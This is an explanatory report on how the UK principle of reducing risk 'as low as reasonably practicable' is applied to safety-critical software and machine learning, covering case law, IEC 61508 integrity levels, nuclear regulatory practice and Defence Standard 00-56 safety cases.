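# Experience applying ALARP to software-intensive and autonomous systems

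## Reasonable practicability and why software rarely has a known failure rate

British health and safety law expects employers and operators to reduce the risks they create to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The rule applies to factories, railways and nuclear reactors, and defence policy extends a version of it to military equipment. In principle, applying the rule means comparing the harm that one more safeguard would prevent with the cost of that safeguard. Engineers can usually work out the harm for a valve or a steel cable from records of how often such parts break, but they usually cannot do so for software, because nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often a given program will fail dangerously.

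The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 phrases the duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats SFAIRP and ALARP as essentially the same.

### The mine roof case and gross disproportion

The test goes back to the death of a coal miner named Edwards, who was travelling along an underground road when a stretch of it gave way. According to *Case Law* (2011), a post on a revision blog for safety students, that stretch had no timber supports although others did, and the National Coal Board argued that the cost of propping every road was prohibitive for the risk involved. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), by the advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 made mine owners absolutely liable for keeping the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner could avoid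 liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

In Edwards, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith explained what such a proof would take. "Reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The case is a slightly odd foundation for a regulatory system. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and it came 25 years before the Act that regulators now use it to interpret.

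In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm buys a safeguard if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, the firm must buy it unless it can show that the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin, which is called gross disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

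There is no formula for cases between those extremes. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis say that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and offer only rules of thumb. These date from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where HSE suggested that costs might run to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats these factors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors, but treats the test as mainly qualitative. Its inspectors ask what more the operator could do and why the operator should not do it, without considering whether the operator can afford the measure.

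Most decisions are made without explicitly weighing risk against sacrifice. Where regulators already recognise good practice for a hazard, meaning standards and methods they accept as showing what is reasonably practicable, HSE expects firms to follow it or do something at least as effective. Explicit weighing is needed where recognised good practice does not cover the hazard, and HSE gives new technology as its example.

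Lawyers have disputed the test itself. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, connects that remark to a proposal from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to ask simply whether a measure is proportionate, a change for which Nail's law firm had lobbied. The government's response of March 2026 accepted the principle of all 47 Taskforce recommendations, though Minhinick, in *Building our nuclear nation*, warns that some will not go forward as proposed. On the proportionality proposal, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that ministers intend to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive. The legislation may take a while, since some of the promised clarifications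 of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September 2026, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

### Three bands of risk

The gross disproportion test determines whether an operator must add a further safeguard, but it does not by itself determine whether an activity is too dangerous to allow, however much the operator has spent. HSE uses a framework that sorts risks into three bands to decide that. It set out the framework most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and still relies on it.

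Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE would rule them out whatever their benefits unless the circumstances were exceptional. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom and are comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if ALARP. People put up with them for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.

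HSE gives rough numerical limits for the tolerable band. The upper limit is a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower limit is one in a million for both. HSE calls these guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the actual fatality rate in 1999/2000 was about one in 21,000. For major industrial sites, HSE has a separate criterion: an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

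ONR is clear that the ALARP duty applies everywhere on the diagram, though people often read it as applying only in the middle. A risk can be ALARP but still unacceptable if it remains too high after everything reasonably practicable has been done. A broadly acceptable risk is not yet ALARP if a cheap improvement is still available.

### A comparison with the numbers filled in

Suppose a chemical plant has a pressure vessel protected by one mechanical relief valve. Pressure rises dangerously about once in ten years. Maintenance records for valves of this type show that they stick shut one time in 1,000. If the valve sticks, the vessel bursts and kills the five people who work beside it.

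The vessel therefore bursts, on average, once in 10,000 years. This example assumes for simplicity that the same five people are always there, so each runs a one in 10,000 risk of death a year, which is inside the tolerable band. The expected toll is 0.0005 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1m, so removing the risk would be worth £500 a year, or £10,000 over the plant's remaining 20 years without discounting. A second valve that removed nearly all of the risk would be worth about £10,000. With a factor of three for workers, the firm must fit it at any price up to about £30,000. The firm would therefore have to buy a valve costing £25,000, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

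If a software shutdown system replaces the mechanical valve and everything else stays the same, the only figure that changes is the chance that the protection fails when needed. Nobody has maintenance records from which to estimate that chance.

| Chance that the shutdown fails when needed | Yearly risk of death to each worker | Benefit of a second safeguard over 20 years | Price up to which the firm must buy it |
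|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | £100 | £300 |

The £25,000 safeguard is clearly worth its cost in the top row and far from worth it in the bottom row. The same uncertainty means the plant's risk could fall anywhere in the tolerable band, from the edge of unacceptable to the edge of broadly acceptable. When inputs are uncertain, HSE recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying the doubtful figure to see whether the answer changes, as it does here.

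### Why testing cannot supply very low rates

Mechanical parts corrode, wear and crack, and a large population of similar valves will do so at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can count these failures. They call them random failures. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are essentially all systematic. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, recalls that safety engineers used to leave systematic failures out of their calculations because they assumed good engineering would eliminate them. Systematic failures are too common in software for engineers to leave them out.

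The obvious remedy is to run the program for a long time and count. Suppose that it fails at some constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it then runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ were high, a long clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, and one can ask how high λ could be before the luck became implausible. Setting the chance of a clean run equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence wanted, and solving for λ gives the zero-failure bound:

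λ < −ln(1 − C) / t

Because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, a run of 3,000 hours without failure is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours. That much running time is practical to collect, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many failure-free hours.

Civil aviation regulators want any catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. In the usual derivation of the target rate, which Thomas gives, a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each condition may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Under the bound, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence requires three billion failure-free hours, or roughly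 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years. The same three billion hours appears in an informative annex to IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard whose safety integrity levels set target failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex.

Even those hours count only under three conditions. The inputs must have the same distribution as the program will meet in service, someone must have noticed every dangerous failure, and nobody may change the software. The last condition causes the most trouble in practice. If engineers fix a failure that turns up after two billion hours, they have a new program, and they must start counting from zero again unless they can prove that the change cannot affect the failure rate. Thomas thinks that most arguments for reusing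 software in safety-critical applications based on its past record violate all three conditions.

More sophisticated testing does not solve this problem. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises two results from 1993, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, which reached the same limit through different branches of statistics. A practical test programme can leave one confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if one was about that confident before starting. Ladkin sees no sound basis for that prior confidence, given that the best developers he knew of still delivered about one defect in every 25,000 lines of code. He estimates that testing can in practice find only faults that appear at least once in about 100,000 hours. In IBM data from 1975 to 1980, however, a third of the reported design errors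 concerned faults likely to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or about 5,000 years.

### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Aviation leaves software out of its failure-rate calculations. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns each program a software level based on how serious its failure would be, and higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. In the standard, its American publisher, RTCA, warns that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and that safety assessors cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Ellims (2015) recalls certification officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration saying in conversation that the one-in-a-billion figure applied only to hardware, and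 that software had to pass an audit of how its developers had built it.

Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that the statistics are mostly misapplied. Their best example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. The chance of failure was never constant, so a formula that assumes a constant chance does not apply. Thomas considers this argument mistaken because, although a bug may be deterministic, the conditions that trigger it arise unpredictably, and probability is the tool for reasoning about them.

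The leap-year program weakens Thomas's argument less than it appears to. Its 35,040 hours without failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 11,700 hours, at 95% confidence. The program actually fails once in four years, or about once in 35,000 hours, so the bound was right. However, the clean run did not justify believing that the program was correct.

The problem in this example becomes serious once testers pool hours from many machines. A thousand copies running through 2017 would have logged 8.76 million hours without failure, enough to claim less than one failure in 2.9 million hours, which is too optimistic by a factor of more than 80. Every copy would then have failed on the same day. Daniels and Tudor similarly argue that running a million copies for an hour each is little evidence of how one copy will behave over a longer run. Their objection is strongest against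 the claims aviation would need, because nobody can collect three billion hours without pooling.

There is a good case for estimating software failure rates at modest levels of reliability, and ALARP gives a reason to do it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a software component A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of one in 100 and C at one in 100,000. Analysts who have no figure for software often enter an unrealistically small one, which makes C dominate the calculated failure rate, so the money for improvements goes to C. If a realistic figure for A is one in 100, A and B fail together at a rate of one in 10,000, ten times as often as C, and the money is going to the wrong part. An estimate for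 A accurate to within a factor of ten would have prevented the error.

Testers can make such estimates for software that acts on demand, because they can count demands instead of hours. Ashmore cites 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim one failure in a million with 99% confidence. His test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a single core would need about four hours. Statistics are unnecessary if a program is small enough to test on every input. A 32-core machine could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags within a day.

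The shutdown system at the chemical plant is this kind of software. About 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that its chance of failure is below one in 1,000. That would cap the benefit of a second safeguard at about £10,000, so the firm could refuse one priced well above £30,000. With 300,000 failure-free demands, it could refuse the £25,000 model too. Software that controls something continuously doesn't have this advantage, because its evidence is measured in hours, and Ashmore concedes that millions of hours of testing stretch plausibility. He also leaves out the case where the requirements are wrong. If the specification gives the wrong pressure for the shutdown, the program will pass all 300,000 tests and the vessel will still burst.

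## Accepted methods in place of a measured failure rate in IEC 61508 and nuclear practice

Engineers who cannot measure how often a program will fail can still control how people write and check it, and regulators have come to accept this as a partial substitute. The main standard for this is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and standards for railways, process plants and machinery derive from it. Under it, engineers work out how reliable a safety function has to be, then choose development methods to match. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the second relies on the judgement of the committee that wrote the standard about which methods suit each level of reliability.

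### From hazard to safety integrity level

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes the usual order of work. Engineers define the equipment and its surroundings, list the hazards in a log, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each. They then specify how much the risk from each hazard must fall and assign that reduction to particular parts of the system. A component that serves several safety functions must meet the strictest of their targets, unless the designers can keep the functions sufficiently separate.

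The standard groups the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection system that acts only when something goes wrong, the target is a probability of failing when needed. For a system that works continuously or faces frequent demands, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns below apply the zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence, to the easier end of each band.

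| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands to show it | Failure-free hours to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 300 | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 30 million |
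| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 | 300 million |

Realistic tests could in principle support even SIL 4 for a shutdown system. For continuous control, the 300 million hours of testing needed would take about 34,000 years on one machine. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000, which is not enough even for SIL 1.

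The chemical plant's pressure vessel shows how an allocation works. Its pressure rises dangerously about once in ten years, and a burst would kill the five people beside it. If an ordinary control system normally keeps the pressure down, once in ten years is close to the lowest rate the plant may assume. The standard does not allow engineers to claim that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they have built it to the standard too.

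Suppose the firm decides that a burst should happen no more than once in 50,000 years. A software shutdown system working alone must then reduce the frequency by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the firm also keeps a mechanical relief valve that sticks one time in 1,000, and the valve and the software fail independently, the software need only supply the remaining factor of five, which is below SIL 1. A fairly cheap valve can therefore save the firm the cost of developing SIL 3 software.

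The result depends heavily on the choice of one in 50,000, which the standard does not supply. Part 5 has an annex on ALARP and tolerable risk (IEC, 2010), but it is only for information, and each country's law and policy determine how much risk is tolerable. Reaching the target also does not show that the risk is ALARP, because each worker would still face a one in 50,000 chance of death a year, which is inside HSE's tolerable band. With a value of £1m per death prevented, a factor of three and 20 years of remaining life, the firm would have to buy any safeguard that cost less than about £6,000 and removed nearly all of that risk.

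Once the software has a SIL, its developers use the tables in Part 3, which list techniques for each stage of the work, from writing the requirements to testing and later modification. For each SIL, the tables rate a technique as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or give no recommendation either way. Higher levels generally call for more techniques and more demanding ones. Completing every step produces a thorough record of the work but does not measure how often the program fails.

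### What compliance proves in law

British health and safety law does not generally require firms to use IEC 61508, but according to Ladkin (2008), HSE compares safety-critical systems with the standard when judging whether their risks are ALARP. At a seminar reported in Process Engineering's *Safety standards*, one delegate complained that some inspectors treated the standard as a de facto regulation and applied it retrospectively to installations they had already accepted. Felix Redmill of Newcastle University, who ran training courses on the standard, replied that HSE neither demands its use nor gives "particular credit" to firms that say they use it.

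Inspectors can compare what a firm did with what the standard recommends, and a firm that did much less will have to explain why its approach was at least as effective. But *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (The 61508 Association, 2009), which advises on equipment older than the standard, makes clear that the legal duty is to reduce the risk and that this duty stays with the organisation. Compliance is good evidence that a firm followed recognised practice for the systems the standard covers. It does not prove that the hazard analysis was complete, that the risk target was strict enough, that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable, or that the software achieves the failure rate attached to its SIL.

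A supplier that cannot demonstrate the required failure rate may still have a legal defence. *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (Bishop, 2016) quotes one that Ladkin set out in a mailing-list discussion. In Ladkin's example, a supplier estimates one failure in 100,000 hours from its methods and experience, and an independent assessor accepts the estimate, but the contract requires a lower rate. The supplier argues that showing one failure in a million hours would take some 45 million hours of unaltered running in an identical environment, which nobody has ever done for such software. It concludes that more testing is not reasonably practicable and that the existing estimate satisfies ALARP. Ladkin adds that people have argued this in court, but does not say how the court ruled.

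The figure of 45 million hours appears to be a mistake, because the zero-failure bound gives 4.6 million at the 99% confidence Ladkin specifies. That is still more than 500 years on one machine, so the testing remains impracticable. The defence is weak because ALARP is a duty to reduce risk, and the defence shows only that measuring the risk more precisely was impracticable. A court could still ask why nobody fitted a mechanical backup. The supplier in the example answers that the client was responsible for the design, so the client would have to explain why there was no backup.

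### Whether rigorous methods produce lower failure rates

Rigorous methods seem to produce fewer defects. Ladkin reports that good practice around 2004 left fewer than one defect per 1,000 delivered lines of code. Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British software company, recorded 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines on a system that advises on helicopter landings aboard ships, and 0.04 on a smart-card security project. Ladkin says that rigorous mathematical procedures demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error. He is much less impressed by development-process models, because nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following one and the quality of the product.

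Even a very low defect count does not establish a failure rate, because one of those four remaining defects might cause a failure every week, or all four might stay dormant for centuries. Habli and colleagues describe a large "inductive gap" between the failure rate a safety function needs and the evidence that its developers followed a good process. The failure rate describes chance events in the world, whereas process evidence bears on how much confidence people are entitled to have. Someone has to argue from the process evidence to the failure rate, and compliance with a standard leaves most of that argument unstated.

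They also quote two specialists who doubted the link. Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each SIL came from value judgements, and that following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL. John McDermid concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher SILs produce software with lower failure rates, though he conceded his assessment was not conclusive. Habli and colleagues would keep the rigorous process because it makes test results and proofs more trustworthy, but they want developers to add an explicit argument showing how that evidence bears on each safety function.

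Ashmore defends process-based methods by pointing to the large volume of safety-critical software already in use. The record of that software is reasonable evidence that the whole arrangement works tolerably well. But it covers complete systems, many with mechanical backups and human operators, so it cannot show how much the tables contributed. It is even weaker evidence for the steps between levels. Each SIL stands for a failure rate ten times lower than the one before, and nothing in the record shows that the extra techniques at SIL 3 achieve that reduction over SIL 2.

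Bishop argues that a program's initial failure rate makes little difference to long-term safety if the program has few dangerous faults, engineers usually fix a fault once it appears, and a fallback normally prevents an accident. Suppose a program starts with four dangerous faults, engineers succeed in fixing a fault nine times out of ten after it causes a failure, and the fallback prevents an accident in all but one failure in 1,000. On average, each fault causes about 1.1 failures before engineers remove it, so the program causes at most about 4.4 failures and 0.0044 accidents over its whole life, however quickly the faults appear.

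This argument requires the software to have few faults, the result that rigorous development has the best record of achieving. It also depends on people noticing each failure, on repairs that add no new faults, and on a fallback that does not fail for the same reason as the software. Without a fallback, the first failure may cause an accident.

### Two assessments for nuclear software

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, requires evidence about both the finished program and how it was made. Its advisory study on machine learning, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), describes this approach as having two "legs". One leg, production excellence, is a demonstration that the work was excellent from the initial specification to the commissioned system. It covers design practice that meets accepted standards, modern quality management and a test programme that checks every function.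 If assessors find weaknesses, the operator must do extra work aimed specifically at them.

The other leg is independent confidence-building measures, in which a team separate from the developers examines the final software, preferably with different techniques, and also checks the design process and the test programme. This partly closes the gap that Habli and colleagues describe, because the independent team looks for evidence in the product itself.

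The Sizewell B power station, which began generating in 1995, relies on software to detect dangerous conditions and shut down its reactor. A separate protection system that does not use software backs it up. Ashmore says analysts estimated the protection software's reliability numerically in the 1990s, and cites a 1995 paper by May, Hughes and Lunn on estimating it from tests. Like the shutdown system at the chemical plant, the software acts on demand, so it suits statistical testing. To claim less than one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence, testers need about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure. The result does not depend on trusting the developers' methods, though good production work must still supply the right specification and a realistic mix of demands. Ashmore says few people use the technique despite this precedent, partly because of philosophical doubts about giving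 software a failure rate and partly because large test programmes were impractical until recently.

The two legs are less clearly defined than they sound. ONR's study finds three possible readings in the regulator's guidance:

- Each leg shows on its own that the software is fit for purpose, and having both adds confidence because they differ.
- Production excellence shows fitness for purpose, and the independent team concentrates on wherever that case looks weak.
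- Production excellence shows only that the process and its documents are excellent, and the independent work has to show that the software is fit for purpose.

The choice of reading matters for ALARP because an inspector deciding whether one more independent check is reasonably practicable needs to know what the check would add. Under the first reading, it adds to a case that has already been made in two ways, while under the third it may be part of the only direct evidence that the software is safe. The study also found few theories connecting particular techniques to the properties that matter in a complete system. For example, developing several versions of a program by different means raises reliability on average, but whether it did so for a specific system, and by how much, needs separate evaluation.

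### How the standards treat AI

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the current edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because it may make software harder to understand, predict and test. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that the standard's writers specifically had in mind AI that corrects faults and reconfigures a control system after something has gone wrong, which would make the system unpredictable. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends nor advises against such use, and Part 7 describes AI as an efficient aid to predicting faults and supporting maintenance. A developer may also justify using a technique that is "not recommended" to the assessor, so the term is not an absolute ban.

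The greater obstacle is that the recommended techniques do not suit a trained neural network. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that engineers can mostly check older, rule-based AI with ordinary methods, but that machine learning usually produces a "black box" they cannot analyse and the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests new tables for particular kinds of AI, with measures as effective at each SIL as the existing ones are for conventional software. But nobody has established how effective the existing measures are. ONR's study says of standards generally that, without explicit validation and a recorded rationale, it is difficult to develop an equivalent for machine learning.

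The 2010 edition is still in force, but a replacement is close. National committees voted on a draft of the software part between February and May 2025 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). A later vote on the general part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and IEC gives the same date for the software part. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition adds requirements for regression testing (rerunning earlier tests after a change) and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its developers have achieved. It clarifies the scope on AI and refers readers to guidance elsewhere, but does not offer a full set of methods.

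The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's general part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, divides AI software into three technology classes. Existing functional safety methods can handle class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. The draft covers class I directly and class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms, although engineers may still apply SILs to the hardware that runs them. The final text may differ.

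TS 22440 follows a technical report, TR 5469, published in January 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* says the report contains much useful information, including a method for AI that existing safety standards do not suit. The report contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin warns that this distinction matters less outside standards committees, because courts treat both kinds of IEC document as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be.

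Ladkin also doubts that the report's description of an AI system applies generally. The report describes a learned model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. Engineers can often check the algorithm with existing IEC 61508 methods. Ladkin contrasts this with a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. The network helped generate the commands that moved the aircraft, a role that the report gives to conventional software.

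The replacement specification was still in committee on 10 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a voting or comment period on the third part, a set of application examples. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that neither IEC 61508 nor the two AI documents provide for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They see a consensus among safety researchers that safety cases are the best available approach for AI, but acknowledge that the empirical evidence for their value is weak.

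### The regulators' positions on machine learning

HSE applies the same legal test to AI as to other technology. In its current statement, HSE explains that the 1974 Act covers any technology because it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Firms must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk, including the risk from cyberattack, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes that benchmarks will develop until AI risk is "no longer novel" and firms can manage it like any other risk.

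The legal position matches HSE's statement of December 2025. The newer version adds a plan to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. Until firms have such guidance and recognised benchmarks, many will have little good practice to follow and will have to weigh risk against sacrifice explicitly.

For nuclear sites, ONR's study concluded that the regulator's safety principles were sound, but that their supporting guidance needed interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning. It assumed that systems stop learning before they enter service, which is the easier case. Even then, the possible inputs are too numerous to test adequately, and a small change in input can abruptly change the output, so two successful tests may miss dangerous behaviour at an input between them. Retraining the system means repeating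 most of the testing.

Both parts of the nuclear approach are hard to apply to machine learning. Production excellence relies on accepted standards, and those for machine learning were new and sometimes poor. The study's worst example was ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving that excludes sensors based on machine learning and requires only about five tests. Independent assessors are supposed to check the finished software completely, but according to the study, it is unclear what "complete" would mean for a system with so many possible inputs. The study recommended clearer guidance on data and on what operators must understand about their systems, work on standards, and research into designs that do not depend on the learned component alone. It also raised the question of how to check a specification that exists only in the training data.

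## UK Defence Standard 00-56 and its change from prescribed methods to argued evidence

Defence Standard 00-56, the main safety standard of Britain's Ministry of Defence, binds suppliers when the ministry writes it into their contracts. The ministry used to tell software suppliers which processes to follow, much as IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each SIL. In 2004 it stopped doing so and asked them to argue, from evidence, that their systems were safe. Complying with a process does not provide such an argument. The change also left suppliers and officials to decide how much evidence was enough.

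### From integrity levels to a safety case

In April 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued interim versions of two standards, 00-56 on the safety of whole systems and 00-55 on software. The second issue of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), used SILs to set how rigorously suppliers had to work. 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), already required suppliers to write a software safety case, a reasoned justification that the software met its safety requirements, but they also had to follow the processes it specified.

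*Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* (McDermid) attributes the pressure for change partly to companies that had used the standards. Issue 3 of 00-56 followed in December 2004. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that the ministry no longer mandated specific processes and instead required explicit arguments based on compelling evidence. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components. A supplier who buys a ready-made operating system cannot change how it was written, but can test it, study its service record and design the rest of the system to contain its failures.

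Issue 4 of the standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2007), clarified the text and removed the "interim" label. It required a safety case with a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that the system was safe for a given use in a given environment. The supplier had to match the amount and quality of evidence to the system's potential risk, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. The evidence also had to be diverse, so that one error would not undermine the whole argument. For example, a supplier might both test the finished program and analyse its code mathematically, because a faulty test rig would not affect the analysis.

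The specific advice on software and complex electronics was now in an optional second part, so a supplier could choose its own methods. But it had to persuade the ministry's duty holder, the named person responsible for the system's safety, that the evidence was sufficient. If they could not agree, they had to negotiate through an independent arbitrator.

### Lost capability as a cost

Issue 4 had its own definition of ALARP, which kept the test of gross disproportion but included in cost "the loss of defence capability as well as financial or other resource costs". Shutting down a dangerous factory machine means losing output that usually has a market price, whereas grounding a military helicopter may mean losing a capability that protects other people's lives or has no price.

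Suppose engineers find a fault in the engine software of a helicopter fleet and judge that it will cause a crash about once in 500,000 flying hours, killing the ten people on board. The fleet flies 10,000 hours a year and a correction will take two years, so the expected number of deaths if it keeps flying is 0.4. With a value of £1m per death prevented and a factor of three, the ministry must ground the fleet unless doing so would cost more than £1.2m. If storing the aircraft and breaking contracts would cost £1m, the ministry has to ground them on money alone.

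Lost capability can reverse that decision. If the helicopters take wounded soldiers to hospital, and planners expect two extra deaths without them, grounding the fleet would cause five times as many deaths as it prevented. That case compares deaths with deaths. If the helicopters do surveillance instead, there may be no agreed way to value the information they gather, yet the duty holder could justify flying on by valuing two years of it at only £200,000. The decision would then depend on two unmeasured numbers, that value and the engineers' figure for the software fault, which was already a judgement.

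In 2013, the ministry's equipment-buying organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), set conditions on this kind of reasoning in *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context*. A duty holder may declare a risk ALARP before the permanent fix is ready, which would not be permissible if money were the only cost. There must be a fully costed programme for the fix, and every practicable interim measure must be in place. The duty holder must also define the operational need closely and state any exclusions, such as non-operational use. If the programme misses its dates, particularly for lack of money, the risk is no longer ALARP.

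Under those conditions, the helicopters might fly only medical missions, with pilots avoiding the engine settings most likely to trigger the fault. Training flights would stop. The conditions prevent a temporary need from being used to justify the risk permanently, but the duty holder cannot use them to work out what surveillance is worth. DE&S also preserved commanders' right to operate outside the ALARP limit for very short periods in exceptional circumstances.

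### The York guidance on software

Suppliers and officials soon needed more help with software than Issue 4 gave them. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues mention the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry commissioned guidance from the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at the University of York, which completed the first issue of its Standard of Best Practice (SoBP) in August 2009.

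According to the guidance, a software safety case has to establish four things. Suppose, for example, that software must prevent a naval gun from firing when its barrel points at part of its own ship.

- **Validity:** the safety requirements are complete and accurate. The forbidden arc must include the mast as well as the deck.
- **Satisfaction:** the software meets those requirements. Tests and analysis must show that it blocks firing throughout the arc.
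- **Traceability:** engineers can follow each requirement up to a hazard and down to the code. They should be able to start from "the gun hits its own ship" and find the instructions that read the barrel's angle.
- **Quality:** the software and its development are sound enough for people to trust the evidence. The program must not crash by dividing by zero, and the version on the ship must be the version that the engineers tested.

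The first of these covers a weakness of statistical testing, which cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong. The group also published reusable argument outlines, which it called patterns. A supplier fills in a pattern with its own claims and evidence, then justifies its choices. The group did not offer any pattern as sufficient by itself, because an argument that works for one system may omit something important about another.

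No supplier can know everything relevant to a program's safety. Menon and colleagues call a gap in this knowledge an assurance deficit, and they sort deficits much as HSE sorts risks. A deficit that could undermine the safety case too badly is intolerable, and the supplier cannot justify it. One with a negligible effect is broadly acceptable. The supplier may accept a deficit between these extremes only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the effect of leaving it.

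To place a deficit, engineers first ask how much the safety argument depends on the claim, then how much the missing information would add to confidence in it. Under ordinary ALARP, the supplier pays for a safeguard that lowers the risk, but here it pays for information about how large the risk is. The group suggested the name ACARP, for "as confident as reasonably practicable".

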